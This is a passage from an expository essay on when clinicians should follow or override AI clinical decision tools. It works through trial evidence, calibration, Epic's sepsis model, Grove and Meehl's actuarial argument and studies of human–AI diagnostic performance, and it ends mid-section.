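In most of these trials, clinicians decided what to do with the tool's output. The Taiwanese physicians received a warning and chose the treatment themselves. Agweyu and colleagues let the Kenyan clinical officers accept, change or ignore the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and found that the officers had followed the advice fully in 195 and partly in 573. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and any checking the officers did.

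Even a sound trial doesn't test the relying approach if its clinicians check a tool's recommendations. Suppose the tool gives ten dangerous recommendations per 1,000 patients and the clinicians in the trial catch eight. Only two patients come to harm, and the trial shows a good average benefit. If a hospital then tells its doctors to follow every recommendation, all ten patients will be at risk.

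Checking can also make a tool look worse than it is. If clinicians in a trial reject a lot of good advice, their patients might have done better had the clinicians followed all of it. Agweyu and colleagues accept that uneven use of their tool may have hidden some of its effect. So a trial in which clinicians could override the tool does not prove that their overrides helped, and it does not support overriding far more often than they did.

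Researchers could settle this with a third group, in which clinicians follow every recommendation. Few would be willing to run it where a mistake could kill someone. MASAI did something similar for one low-risk decision by letting the program's score determine whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram. At least one radiologist still read every image, so the score did not determine the diagnosis. Some tools work without a clinician's review, such as a system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage. In a trial of 900 people that Sánchez cites, it detected 87.2% of those with eye damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. These figures measure accuracy, not whether fewer people lost their sight.

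### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Even if a trial showed that following every recommendation is best on average, some patients would be worse off. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, clinicians working alone misjudge whether 120 have a disease, and the AI misjudges 80.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 850 | 70 | 920 |
| AI wrong | 30 | 50 | 80 |
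| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

If the clinicians follow the AI every time, the number of errors falls from 120 to 80. This is a net reduction of 40, because following the AI corrects the clinicians' mistakes on 70 patients but introduces new mistakes on 30 whom they would have judged correctly. Both misjudge another 50 patients, for whom following the AI makes no difference. Whether this is fair to the 30 is an ethical question that can't be settled from the table.

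The clinician can see whether the AI agrees, but not whether either of them is right. They agree on 900 patients, including 50 whom both get wrong, and disagree on 100. The AI is right in 70 of those disagreements and the clinician in the other 30. Overriding the AI can therefore be expected to help only if something about the patient makes this case likely to be one of the 30. If clinicians knew exactly when to override, they would make 50 errors, 30 fewer than if they always followed the AI.

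A trial would not reveal these cells. It treats one group with the tool and another without it, so at best it gives the two totals, 80 errors and 120. The totals would be the same if the AI were wrong only on patients whom the clinicians also misjudged, and following it would then correct 40 errors and introduce none. At the other extreme, the AI and the clinicians might never be wrong about the same patient, and following the AI would correct 120 errors and introduce 80. The average benefit is the same in all three cases, but the number of patients for whom following the AI introduces an error ranges from 0 to 80.

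To fill in the cells, researchers need both judgements on the same patients. Ba Srada and colleagues describe a study of 461 virtual urgent-care visits that came close to this. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendation better in 20.8% of visits and the physician's better in 11.3%. So if the physicians had always followed the AI, about one patient in five would have received better advice and about one in nine worse advice. The real proportions could be quite different, because the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the study left out cases where the AI's confidence was low.

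The counts also give every error the same weight. The 70 corrected mistakes might be missed sprains and the 30 new ones missed heart attacks, or the other way round. Someone would have to weigh the consequences before concluding that 40 fewer errors made patients healthier.

### Which group a patient belongs to

When a tool reports a 26% risk for a patient, the number comes from a reference class, the group of similar patients in which the event was counted. Each patient belongs to many such groups, and the risk differs between them.

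Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with health record software, makes an alert for sepsis, which is organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. At one of the four, Oregon Health & Science University, the figure was 6.4%, and among patients there whose score reached 29 out of 100, it was 26%. All three percentages are correct, and an Oregon patient with a score of 29 belongs to all three groups.

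Patients in a narrower class have more in common with the patient being treated, but there are fewer of them, so the estimate is less certain. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. If 20% of 400 similar patients had sepsis, the estimate is uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction. With 25 similar patients, the uncertainty is about sixteen points. A class defined by everything about the patient contains only that patient, so it provides no statistics from which to make an estimate.

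Reichenbach's rule also gives no way to choose between two narrow classes that overlap. A patient may have had a transplant, which raises the risk of infection, and also be young and fit, which lowers it. If there are statistics for transplant patients and for young adults, but hardly any for young transplant patients, somebody has to decide how to combine the two sets of statistics.

A machine learning model groups patients by its inputs and the patterns it finds in past records, so its estimate applies to patients who look alike on those inputs. The doctor may know something else about the patient, such as high blood pressure, which the kidney test leaves out. This puts the patient in a narrower group, but usually one without any statistics. The doctor then has good reason to think the risk is higher than reported, but no good way to tell by how much.

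### What a calibrated risk promises

A model is calibrated if the risks it reports match how often the event happens. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the event. In symbols, if *R* is the reported risk and *Y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, calibration means that P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*) = *r* for every *r* the model reports.

Calibration is valuable to anyone who has to decide at what risk to treat. If the true rate among patients with a reported risk of 20% were 5%, doctors would treat many people needlessly. But calibration only describes the average among patients who receive the same number. Suppose 100 patients have a reported risk of 20%. Half of them have cancer, which the model does not take into account, and their true rate is 35%. The rate among the other half is 5%. Twenty of the 100 will have the event, as predicted, although the reported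 risk is wrong for both halves. A doctor who knows that a patient has cancer therefore has a reason to depart from the reported risk, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

Calibration also does not guarantee that a model is useful. A program that gave every patient in the four health systems a sepsis risk of 3.3% would be calibrated for the group as a whole, but it would not help a doctor decide whom to examine first. For that, a model must rank patients well, which is usually measured by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random ranking gives 0.5.

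A good AUC does not guarantee good calibration either. If a programmer halved every risk a well-calibrated model produced, the order of the patients and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but the risks would all be too low. Published evidence often covers only the ranking. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected 22 independent studies of Epic's tools but could not compare calibration because most studies had not reported it.

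### Equally good models, different risks

Two models can rank patients equally well and still give the same patient different risk estimates. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, using QRISK, a score that English GPs use to estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. They built several versions from the records of almost four million patients. The versions differed in reasonable ways, such as whether they allowed for the gradual decline in heart disease over the years.

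The versions performed almost identically on the usual measures. But when one version put patients' risk at 9% to 10%, the most elaborate version put most of the same patients between about 4% and 16%. English guidelines at the time recommended offering a statin from 10%, so whether a doctor offered one could depend on which version a statistician had chosen.

The versions can give similar results on average but different risk estimates for the same patient, because developers judge a model by its results across thousands of people. If one version overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others, and a second version does the reverse, both can get the same overall score. Accounting for the decline in heart disease would remove much, but not all, of the difference between estimates that Pate and colleagues found.

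A patient's estimated risk also depends on chance, because a model built from a different sample of the same population would give a somewhat different estimate, especially if the sample were small. Developers can measure this variation by repeatedly resampling their own data, rebuilding the model each time and comparing the risks it gives the same person. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should examine and report this uncertainty for individuals. A doctor who saw a risk of "12%, but plausibly between 5% and 22%" would know that the patient could fall on either side of a 10% threshold.

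Reasonable versions of the same model can give one patient different risk estimates. This weakens the case for following an estimate without question when it is close to a decision threshold. It matters less when the risk is very high or very low, because every version may then lead to the same decision. The variation is a poor reason to trust the doctor's estimate instead, since two doctors can also disagree widely about the same patient.

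### How effects differ around an average

Even a correct risk estimate doesn't show how much the patient would gain from treatment. Kravitz, Duan and Braslow (2004), in *Evidence-Based Medicine, Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects, and the Trouble with Averages*, named four ways patients differ: their risk without treatment, their response to it, their susceptibility to side effects, and how much they care about each possible outcome.

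A difference in baseline risk can be enough to turn a benefit into a harm. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of strokes in everyone and causes serious bleeding in 1% of the people who take it. Among 100 patients with a 20% risk of stroke, it prevents five strokes and causes one bleed. Among 100 patients with a 2% risk, it prevents half a stroke on average and still causes one bleed. A trial with equal numbers of both would show a clear average benefit, with 2.75 strokes prevented and one bleed caused per 100 patients. But if a bleed is as bad as a stroke, the drug does more harm than good in the low-risk half of the trial.

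AI decision support can reduce this problem, since a good risk model separates patients with a 20% risk from those with a 2% risk. This is a good reason to rely on it, because doctors who treat everyone according to the trial's average will do worse. But the model normally can't identify who bleeds easily unless its developers trained it on that too, and it cannot account for a particular patient's preference to risk a stroke rather than a bleed.

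The tool's benefit is also uneven. In the Taiwanese trial, Lin and colleagues found that deaths fell mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate was 31% lower with the warnings. This is to be expected, because the program sent no warnings about other patients. If the flagged tenth accounted for the whole difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients, the warnings prevented about seven deaths per 100 flagged patients and none among the rest. The average reduction of 0.7 percentage points would then not describe either group.

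Even among the flagged patients, nobody can say who survived because of a warning. Each patient was in only one group, so their outcome in the other is unknown. A 31% lower death rate could mean that every patient gained a little, or that many gained a lot while the extra intensive care harmed a few. Subgroup results can narrow the possibilities, but the groups are smaller, so chance affects the results more. Lin and colleagues planned this comparison before they saw the data, which makes it more credible than one chosen afterwards.

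### An average that failed locally

A hospital that assumes a model's average performance will hold for its own patients can be badly wrong. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, reporting AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

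One likely reason is that the model counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent accuracy came from the doctors' suspicions. An alert that comes after a doctor has prescribed antibiotics is of little use to that doctor.

Later studies found that the model's performance varied greatly between hospitals. Patel and colleagues list AUCs from nine other hospitals that range from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The average over all the studies was 0.65, but that average would have badly misled a doctor at the worst of these hospitals.

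Epic released a second version in 2022. The first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, but hospitals train the new one on their own patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. In the 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, a large improvement over 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. They did not measure whether fewer patients died, and most alerts were still false. When each hospital set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

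The University of Michigan and Emory Healthcare had each trained the model on their own patients, but they needed very different thresholds to catch 60% of cases. Michigan had to flag every patient who scored 14 or more, while Emory could flag only those who scored 37 or more. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

A tool can also work for a hospital's patients overall but fail for one group of them. Epic's first readmission model, which predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days, had an AUC of 0.72 at Duke University Hospital. Among 467 Duke patients who went home on intravenous antibiotics, the AUC was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.58), so the model would give a doctor little help in deciding which of them needs an early visit. These patients were all fairly ill, and a fifth of them returned within the period studied, so there was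 less difference between them for the model to detect.

The new sepsis model probably has a similar weakness. It did better at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues conclude that it is likely less effective for sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay. This is an inference, because they did not test the two kinds of sepsis separately and the hospitals differed in other ways. They found no sign that the model worked unusually badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity.

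Some subgroup results favour the tool. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that in MASAI, screening found 71.1% of cancers in women with extremely dense breasts when radiologists had AI support and 60% when they did not. A doctor might have suspected that the AI would fail these women, because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. Gommers and colleagues found one exception to the overall gain. AI support did not clearly improve sensitivity for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

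### What local validation can repair

Local validation means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a model silently, calculating scores without showing them to anyone, and compare the scores with what happens to the patients. This would reveal many of the failures described above. Others concern a single patient, and only someone who examines or talks to that patient can find them.

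| Problem | Who can find it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The same score means a different risk at this hospital | The hospital, through local validation | Recalibrate the model or choose another threshold |
| The tool ranks one group of patients badly | The hospital, if the group is large enough | Retrain the tool or stop using it for that group |
| A software update changes the scores | The hospital, by testing each new version | Postpone the update or adjust the threshold |
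| A measurement for this patient is wrong | The clinician | Repeat it |
| An important fact is not among the inputs | The clinician | Take it into account when deciding |
| The patient weighs the outcomes differently | The clinician, by asking | Choose the treatment with the patient |

When a model's faults can be fixed locally, the hospital is better placed to fix them than its doctors are. A doctor at Michigan who saw 20 patients with sepsis in a year could not have worked out that the threshold should be 14. If each doctor corrected for the faults from memory, patients with the same score would receive different care depending on who was on duty. A doctor who relies on the tool therefore needs to know that someone has tested it locally and will test it again after changes.

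But the hospital needs enough patients to learn from. Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for training the second sepsis model, which a small hospital may take years to collect. Almost no hospital will see enough patients with rare conditions or unusual combinations of illnesses to test the model on them, and these are often the patients doctors have doubts about.

The new sepsis model gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour in hospital until the blood count result arrives. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and without a blood count, so the model could not have warned anyone in time. The hospital can try to speed up its blood tests, but until it does, doctors have to recognise these cases themselves.

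For other patients, the score misses something a visitor can see. A man may have a low score because his temperature and blood tests are nearly normal, but his daughter tells the nurse that he has been unusually confused since the morning. Sudden confusion can be an early sign of sepsis, and a model that works from the health record cannot use it until somebody writes it down. Once the doctor knows about the confusion, the low score is no longer a good estimate for this man. The doctor has no count of similar patients to replace it with, so has to judge how much the confusion should change the decision.

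## When overriding a recommendation helps patients

A doctor who learns that a patient is suddenly confused may treat for sepsis despite a low AI risk score. Whether such overrides help patients as a group depends on how often the doctor is right.

### Counting right and wrong overrides

A clinician who checks a recommendation and agrees with it gives the patient the same treatment as one who never checked. Checking can therefore change outcomes only through overrides. Suppose clinicians use a tool for *N* patients and override it for a share *o* of them. The clinician is right in a share *c* of the overrides, and the AI was right in a share *a*. Compared with following every recommendation:

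change in correct decisions = *N* × *o* × (*c* − *a*)

So overrides add correct decisions only if *c* is greater than *a*. If there are two possible answers, such as disease or no disease, one side must be right whenever they differ, so *c* must be more than one half. With three or more possible answers, both sides can be wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change the number of correct decisions.

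In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the AI was right in 70 of its 100 disagreements with the clinicians. The total number of errors depends on which of those 100 recommendations the clinicians override.

| Clinicians override | Clinician right | AI right | Errors among 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 20 disagreements, chosen well | 12 | 8 | 76 |
| 20 disagreements, chosen at random | 6 | 14 | 88 |
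| All 100 disagreements | 30 | 70 | 120 |
| Only the 30 in which they are right | 30 | 0 | 50 |

The clinicians need some way to tell which recommendations to override, and their own confidence might help. Suppose they feel sure in 12 of the 30 disagreements where they are right and in 8 of the 70 where the AI is right. If they override only when they feel sure, they will be right 12 times out of 20. But if they instead feel sure in 14 of the 70, they will be right only 12 times out of 26, and the overrides will do more harm than good, even though the clinicians feel sure twice as often when they are right (40%) as when they are wrong (20%).

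### When one error is worse than the other

The count treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. The economist Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, works out how the decision changes when they differ. Let *F* be the harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease and *M* the harm of failing to treat one who does. If *p* is the probability of disease given everything the clinician knows, treatment is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

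*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed disease and a needless treatment are equally harmful, the threshold for treating is a 50% chance of disease. If a missed disease is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10%. A doctor should then treat against the tool's advice even when the chance of disease is only slightly above 10%, but should withhold a recommended treatment only when at least 90% sure that the patient is healthy.

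Overrides can therefore help patients even when most of them are wrong. Suppose the clinicians treat 20 patients whom the tool would have left untreated, and only four have the disease. The overrides prevent four missed cases but add 16 needless treatments, so the number of errors rises from 80 to 92. Total harm still falls, because four missed cases would have done as much harm as 36 needless treatments.

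Overrides can also do harm even when most of them are right. Most alerts from Epic's newer sepsis model were false, so a doctor who ignored them all would usually be right, but the flagged patients who did have sepsis might go untreated.

Thresholds can be far lower than 10%. One American guideline that Manski discusses recommends annual surveillance for women whose five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is below 1.7%, and a more aggressive option for women at higher risk. Under the formula, a threshold of 1.7% makes sense if having cancer without the extra treatment is about 58 times as bad as having the treatment without needing it. But the more aggressive options range from more frequent mammograms to removing the breasts, which differ greatly in how much harm they do. Women also differ in how much they mind each outcome. A doctor may therefore be right to depart from the guideline for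 a particular woman even if her estimated risk is correct.

### Grove and Meehl's argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl began comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas in the 1940s. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) collected 136 studies in which people and a mechanical rule had predicted the same thing, such as a diagnosis or a parole violation. The rule was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. A difference counted as clear if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. In most studies the clinicians had all the information the rule used, and more.

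Grove and Meehl use these results to argue that clinicians' overrides do not help on balance. Clinicians and the formula are right equally often when they agree, so if clinicians were right more often than the formula when they disagreed with it, they would be more accurate overall. In these studies they were not, so their overrides cannot have been right more often than the recommendations they replaced. This is the override rule in reverse, because if the change in correct decisions is zero or negative, *c* cannot be greater than *a*.

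The logic is sound, but Grove and Meehl overstate the result when they conclude that such departures "tend to be incorrect". That fits the 64 studies in which the formula was more accurate. In the 64 studies in which the formula and the clinicians were about equally accurate, the departures must have been right about as often as the formula, so they did little good or harm. The argument also covers disagreements in which the clinician had not seen the formula's answer and so could not knowingly override it.

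The computer scientist Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains why formulas so reliably outperform clinicians. He assumes that the clinician and the formula have the same data, that there are only a few possible outcomes, and that researchers judge both by their average accuracy. The best prediction for a patient then depends only on how often the outcome occurs among patients with the same data. If 30% of them have a disease, and a false alarm counts as much as a missed case, the best yes-or-no answer for all of them is "no disease". A clinician who says "disease" for some of them without further information will, on average, be right less often.

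Recht calls this a rigged game, because judging by averages favours a method that works with averages. He argues that the people affected by a decision care more about its effect on them than about the average. But a patient who cares only about their own case still has reason to want the better odds. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers or one with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he will fire only once.

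Recht's stronger point is that studies leave out benefits doctors often consider, such as letting a patient stay at home with a dying spouse. Overriding a recommendation for that reason can help the patient and still count as an error in a study of accuracy.

### The broken leg

Recht's proof does not apply when the clinician has a fact that the formula lacks. Meehl's best-known example is a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Anyone would override it after learning that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Psychologists call this a broken-leg case, meaning one with a rare, decisive fact that the tool does not take into account. Each such fact may be too rare for developers to include, but Grove and Meehl point out that many different ones can together affect a sizeable group of people.

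They give two reasons why the example is convincing. Anyone can see the cast, so the fact is almost certain. Everyone also knows that a person in a hip cast cannot easily go out, so the consequence is almost certain too. A medical equivalent would be a tool recommending penicillin for a patient whose records don't show that it once nearly killed them.

Most reasons for an override are weaker. The daughter who says her father has been confused since the morning may be right, but some drugs and other conditions besides sepsis can also cause confusion. Grove and Meehl warn that when clinicians defend an override with the broken-leg example, often neither the fact they rely on nor its consequence is certain. Clinicians also tend to remember cases where an override would have corrected the formula and forget cases where it would have caused a mistake.

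But Grove and Meehl concede that good overrides may be hidden among the bad. Clinicians often disagree with a formula without having noticed anything special, because they weigh the same facts differently from the formula or inconsistently from one day to the next. In the example of 1,000 patients, 10 of the 100 disagreements might be broken-leg cases, with the clinician right in nine of them. The clinician might also be right in 21 of the other 90, making 30 of the 100 in total, as before. Overriding all 100 would still raise the errors from 80 to 120, but overriding only the ten would cut them to 72.

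Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that clinicians generally accept that the formula predicts better than they do, and set a high threshold for overriding it. A vague sense that the patient is unusual would not meet that threshold. They also warn that discouraging all overrides could make predictions worse, because clinicians might give up the helpful overrides and keep weighing ordinary facts badly.

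In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. Evidence has since come from criminal justice, where staff can move an offender into a higher or lower risk category than a standard assessment gives. Parent et al. (2022), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, cite two studies in which such overrides made the assessment less predictive, even though staff are meant to use them only in exceptional cases. The staff may sometimes have wanted to be cautious rather than accurate, and their work differs a lot from medicine. But the results suggest that people who are told to override only in rare cases may still choose the wrong ones.

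### What clinicians know that the tool does not

Doctors can examine and talk to patients, so they should come across more broken-leg facts than a parole board that works mainly from files. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of such knowledge in the records of 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. To help with this, they can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as whether the patient has liver disease.

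Alur and colleagues compared patients who had the same score. At most values of the score, the patients whom doctors admitted were more likely to have a bad outcome than those they sent home. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the score, the admitted patients would have done no worse, so the doctors must have used information that the score does not convey. Overall, the score was still highly competitive with the doctors' decisions.

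A doctor can have useful information that an algorithm lacks and still be wrong to override it. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain score come to harm, but only 15% of those a doctor would send home. The doctor has noticed something the score misses. But if the right policy is to admit anyone whose risk is above 5%, sending those patients home is still a mistake. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), an earlier study of the same problem, says that people need extra information to improve on an algorithm, and that success also depends on how they combine that information with the algorithm's output.

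Doctors who had seen the patient have sometimes predicted better than a formula. In one study described by Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, a critical care doctor who had examined the patients did better than APACHE-II, a score for the severely ill. But its successor, APACHE-III, predicted survival in intensive care better than doctors did. Dawes and his co-authors recommend adding the facts that clinicians find useful to the formula and using data to set their weights. They knew of only a few experiments in which people saw a formula's answer and could try to improve on it, and in those the people did worse than the formula alone.

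Adding facts to a tool works well for common findings, but developers cannot estimate how much weight to give a finding that occurs in only a handful of patients. Developers may need to add fewer facts by hand in future because, as Recht notes, language models can now process health records. Doctors have less reason to override a tool that can process more of the notes.

In *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, the psychiatrist Luchins (2012) doubts that doctors can write down everything they know. He compares medicine to chess, in which masters recognise thousands of patterns without being able to state the rules they use. On this view, a doctor's expertise includes knowing that a particular fact should change the decision. Luchins also objects that most comparisons of doctors with formulas test a single choice between a few options, whereas the harder task in practice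 is often to recognise what needs deciding.

Luchins describes a study of trainee doctors who admitted 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to a coronary care unit, including many who did not need it. The researchers planned to give the doctors a card with a formula based on seven findings. The doctors' decisions improved after they heard about the formula, before they had the card, and remained better after the researchers took the cards away. Luchins concludes that the doctors had learned which signs to look for, not how to do the calculation. The study suggests that doctors can sometimes match a formula without using it, but it does not suggest that they can tell when the formula is wrong.

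### More information or better judgement

Manski compares following a guideline with leaving the decision to the clinician. Suppose the guideline uses some facts about the patient, *x*, and the clinician also sees further facts, *w*. If the clinician knew the true probability of each outcome for patients with the same *x* and *w*, and chose the best treatment accordingly, no guideline based on *x* alone could do better. If *w* were irrelevant, the clinician would choose the treatment the guideline recommends. The same reasoning applies to an AI tool with a fixed set of inputs.

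Manski's example is the Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool from the US National Cancer Institute, which uses eight facts about a woman. One is the number of her mother, sisters and daughters who have had breast cancer, but the tool doesn't include how many such relatives she has or how old they are. That number is the same for a woman whose only sister had the disease as for a woman with one affected sister and four healthy ones. The tool also leaves out aunts, grandmothers and heavy drinking. A doctor can easily ask about all of these.

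But clinicians do not know the true probabilities, and may give an aunt's cancer far too much weight or too little. Manski therefore describes a choice between guidelines that omit relevant facts and clinicians who misjudge them. Which is better depends on how much the extra facts matter and how badly clinicians judge them. He knew of no evidence on whether women do better when doctors follow the breast cancer guidelines or decide for themselves.

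He doubts that the studies Meehl and others collected can settle the question, partly because they compared predictions of illness rather than judgements of what patients want. Most also recorded yes-or-no predictions, which show little about the probabilities behind them. A doctor who says a woman will not get breast cancer could have in mind a risk of 1% or 40%, which fall on opposite sides of a 1.7% threshold.

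If a tool is more accurate than clinicians who decide alone, the clinicians' misjudgements reduce accuracy more than their extra facts improve it. Clinicians can still use those facts by starting from the tool's estimate and changing it only for a fact that the tool leaves out, as Grove and Meehl's high threshold would require. They then avoid reweighing the facts the tool has already used, which is where they are most likely to do worse than the tool.

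### A study of ear diagnoses

Few studies report enough detail to count right and wrong overrides, but a recent one from South Korea comes close. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked three professors and ten trainees to diagnose 100 endoscope images of eardrums. The doctors mainly had to decide whether each image showed chronic otitis media (which the researchers defined by a hole in the eardrum), fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, the same doctors diagnosed the images again, this time with the AI's answers shown to them. The AI diagnosed 95 of the 100 images correctly.

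The doctors made 1,300 diagnoses in each round. They were right in 64% of them the first time and 90% (1,171) with the AI. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have been right in 95% (1,235), or 64 more diagnoses.

In 499 cases, a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and rejected it in 104. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 33 cases, so *c* was 0.32. With three possible answers, the doctor and the AI could both be wrong, but the published counts imply that the AI was right in 64 to 69 of the 104. Accepting the AI's answer in all 104 cases would therefore have produced 31 to 36 more correct diagnoses.

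The rest of the shortfall came from 33 cases in which a doctor had originally given the same correct answer as the AI but gave a wrong one three months later, despite seeing the AI's answer. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation in how a doctor reads the same image. Grove and Meehl suspected that this kind of inconsistency caused many bad departures from a formula.

The doctors were quite good at finding the AI's mistakes. Each of the 13 doctors saw the AI's five wrong answers, and the counts imply that they corrected 33 to 38 of these 65 cases. They also replaced 97 to 102 of the 1,235 correct answers with wrong ones. That is only about 8%, but correct answers were 19 times as common as wrong ones. To improve on the AI, the doctors would have had to correct its wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which they rejected its right ones, and they did so at only six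 or seven times the rate. If the AI had been right 99% of the time, they would have had to do so at more than 99 times the rate.

The five junior residents, the least experienced trainees, accounted for most of the loss from rejections. They were right in 8 of their 48 rejections, while the AI was right in at least 30. The professors were right in 11 of 26 and the AI in 12 to 15, so their rejections made little difference. The senior residents were right in 14 of 30, and the AI may have been right slightly more or less often. These groups are too small to show how much experience is enough, but they suggest that a single rule for all doctors could be a mistake.

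The study provides little evidence about broken-leg cases, because the doctors saw only the image that the AI had analysed. In a clinic they could have moved the endoscope, asked about pain and tested the patient's hearing. They also spent a median of three seconds on each image, although they were allowed a minute. These conditions gave the AI every advantage that Recht describes.

The three-month gap makes it hard to interpret the doctors' rejections of the AI's answers. Yi and colleagues did not ask for a fresh diagnosis just before showing the AI's, so some doctors may have already changed their minds. All of the doctors also worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

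The researchers left out any image on which two specialists had disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases and made both the AI and the doctors look more accurate. All 33 correct rejections came from the five images that the AI got wrong, so another set of 100 images could have given a noticeably different result.

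## What happened in studies where clinicians could override the AI

The ear doctors did much better when they could see the AI's answers, but the AI alone did better still. Many other experiments have had the same result. Overrides have helped in some settings. Whether they help depends mainly on how good the people are compared with the tool and whether they have information the tool lacks.

### Pooled results

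To find out whether overrides help, researchers need to know how well people do alone, how well the tool does alone, and how well people do when they see its output and make the final decision. The 136 older studies that Grove and Meehl collected mostly compared people's judgments to a formula's, so they offer little evidence about what happens when people can see the formula's answer.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews, and the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

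On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. When the AI was better alone, people using it did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI did by itself. When people were better alone, using the AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, so the combination beat both.

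Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the rule that overrides help only if the person is right more often than the recommendations they replace.

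The results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any one tool. The true losses may be a little smaller than measured, because picking the better of two scores favours whichever was lucky. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the overall result, since journals would more likely have favoured studies in which people and AI did well together.

Liu and colleagues pooled 52 clinical studies in 2025 and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. But clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians who used a language model did not consistently do better than the model alone. They described the evidence as preliminary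 and highly uncertain.

Most of this research measures performance on a task, not patients' health. Of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 121 reported favourable results, but some of them counted time savings or user satisfaction as success. Among the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. The other 31 can show that AI helped clinicians, but not whether their overrides improved on the AI. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions measured what happened to patients.

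### Rejecting correct advice

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer, and early cancers are hard to spot during an endoscopy. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists who judged videos of the condition with and without an AI that highlights suspicious areas.

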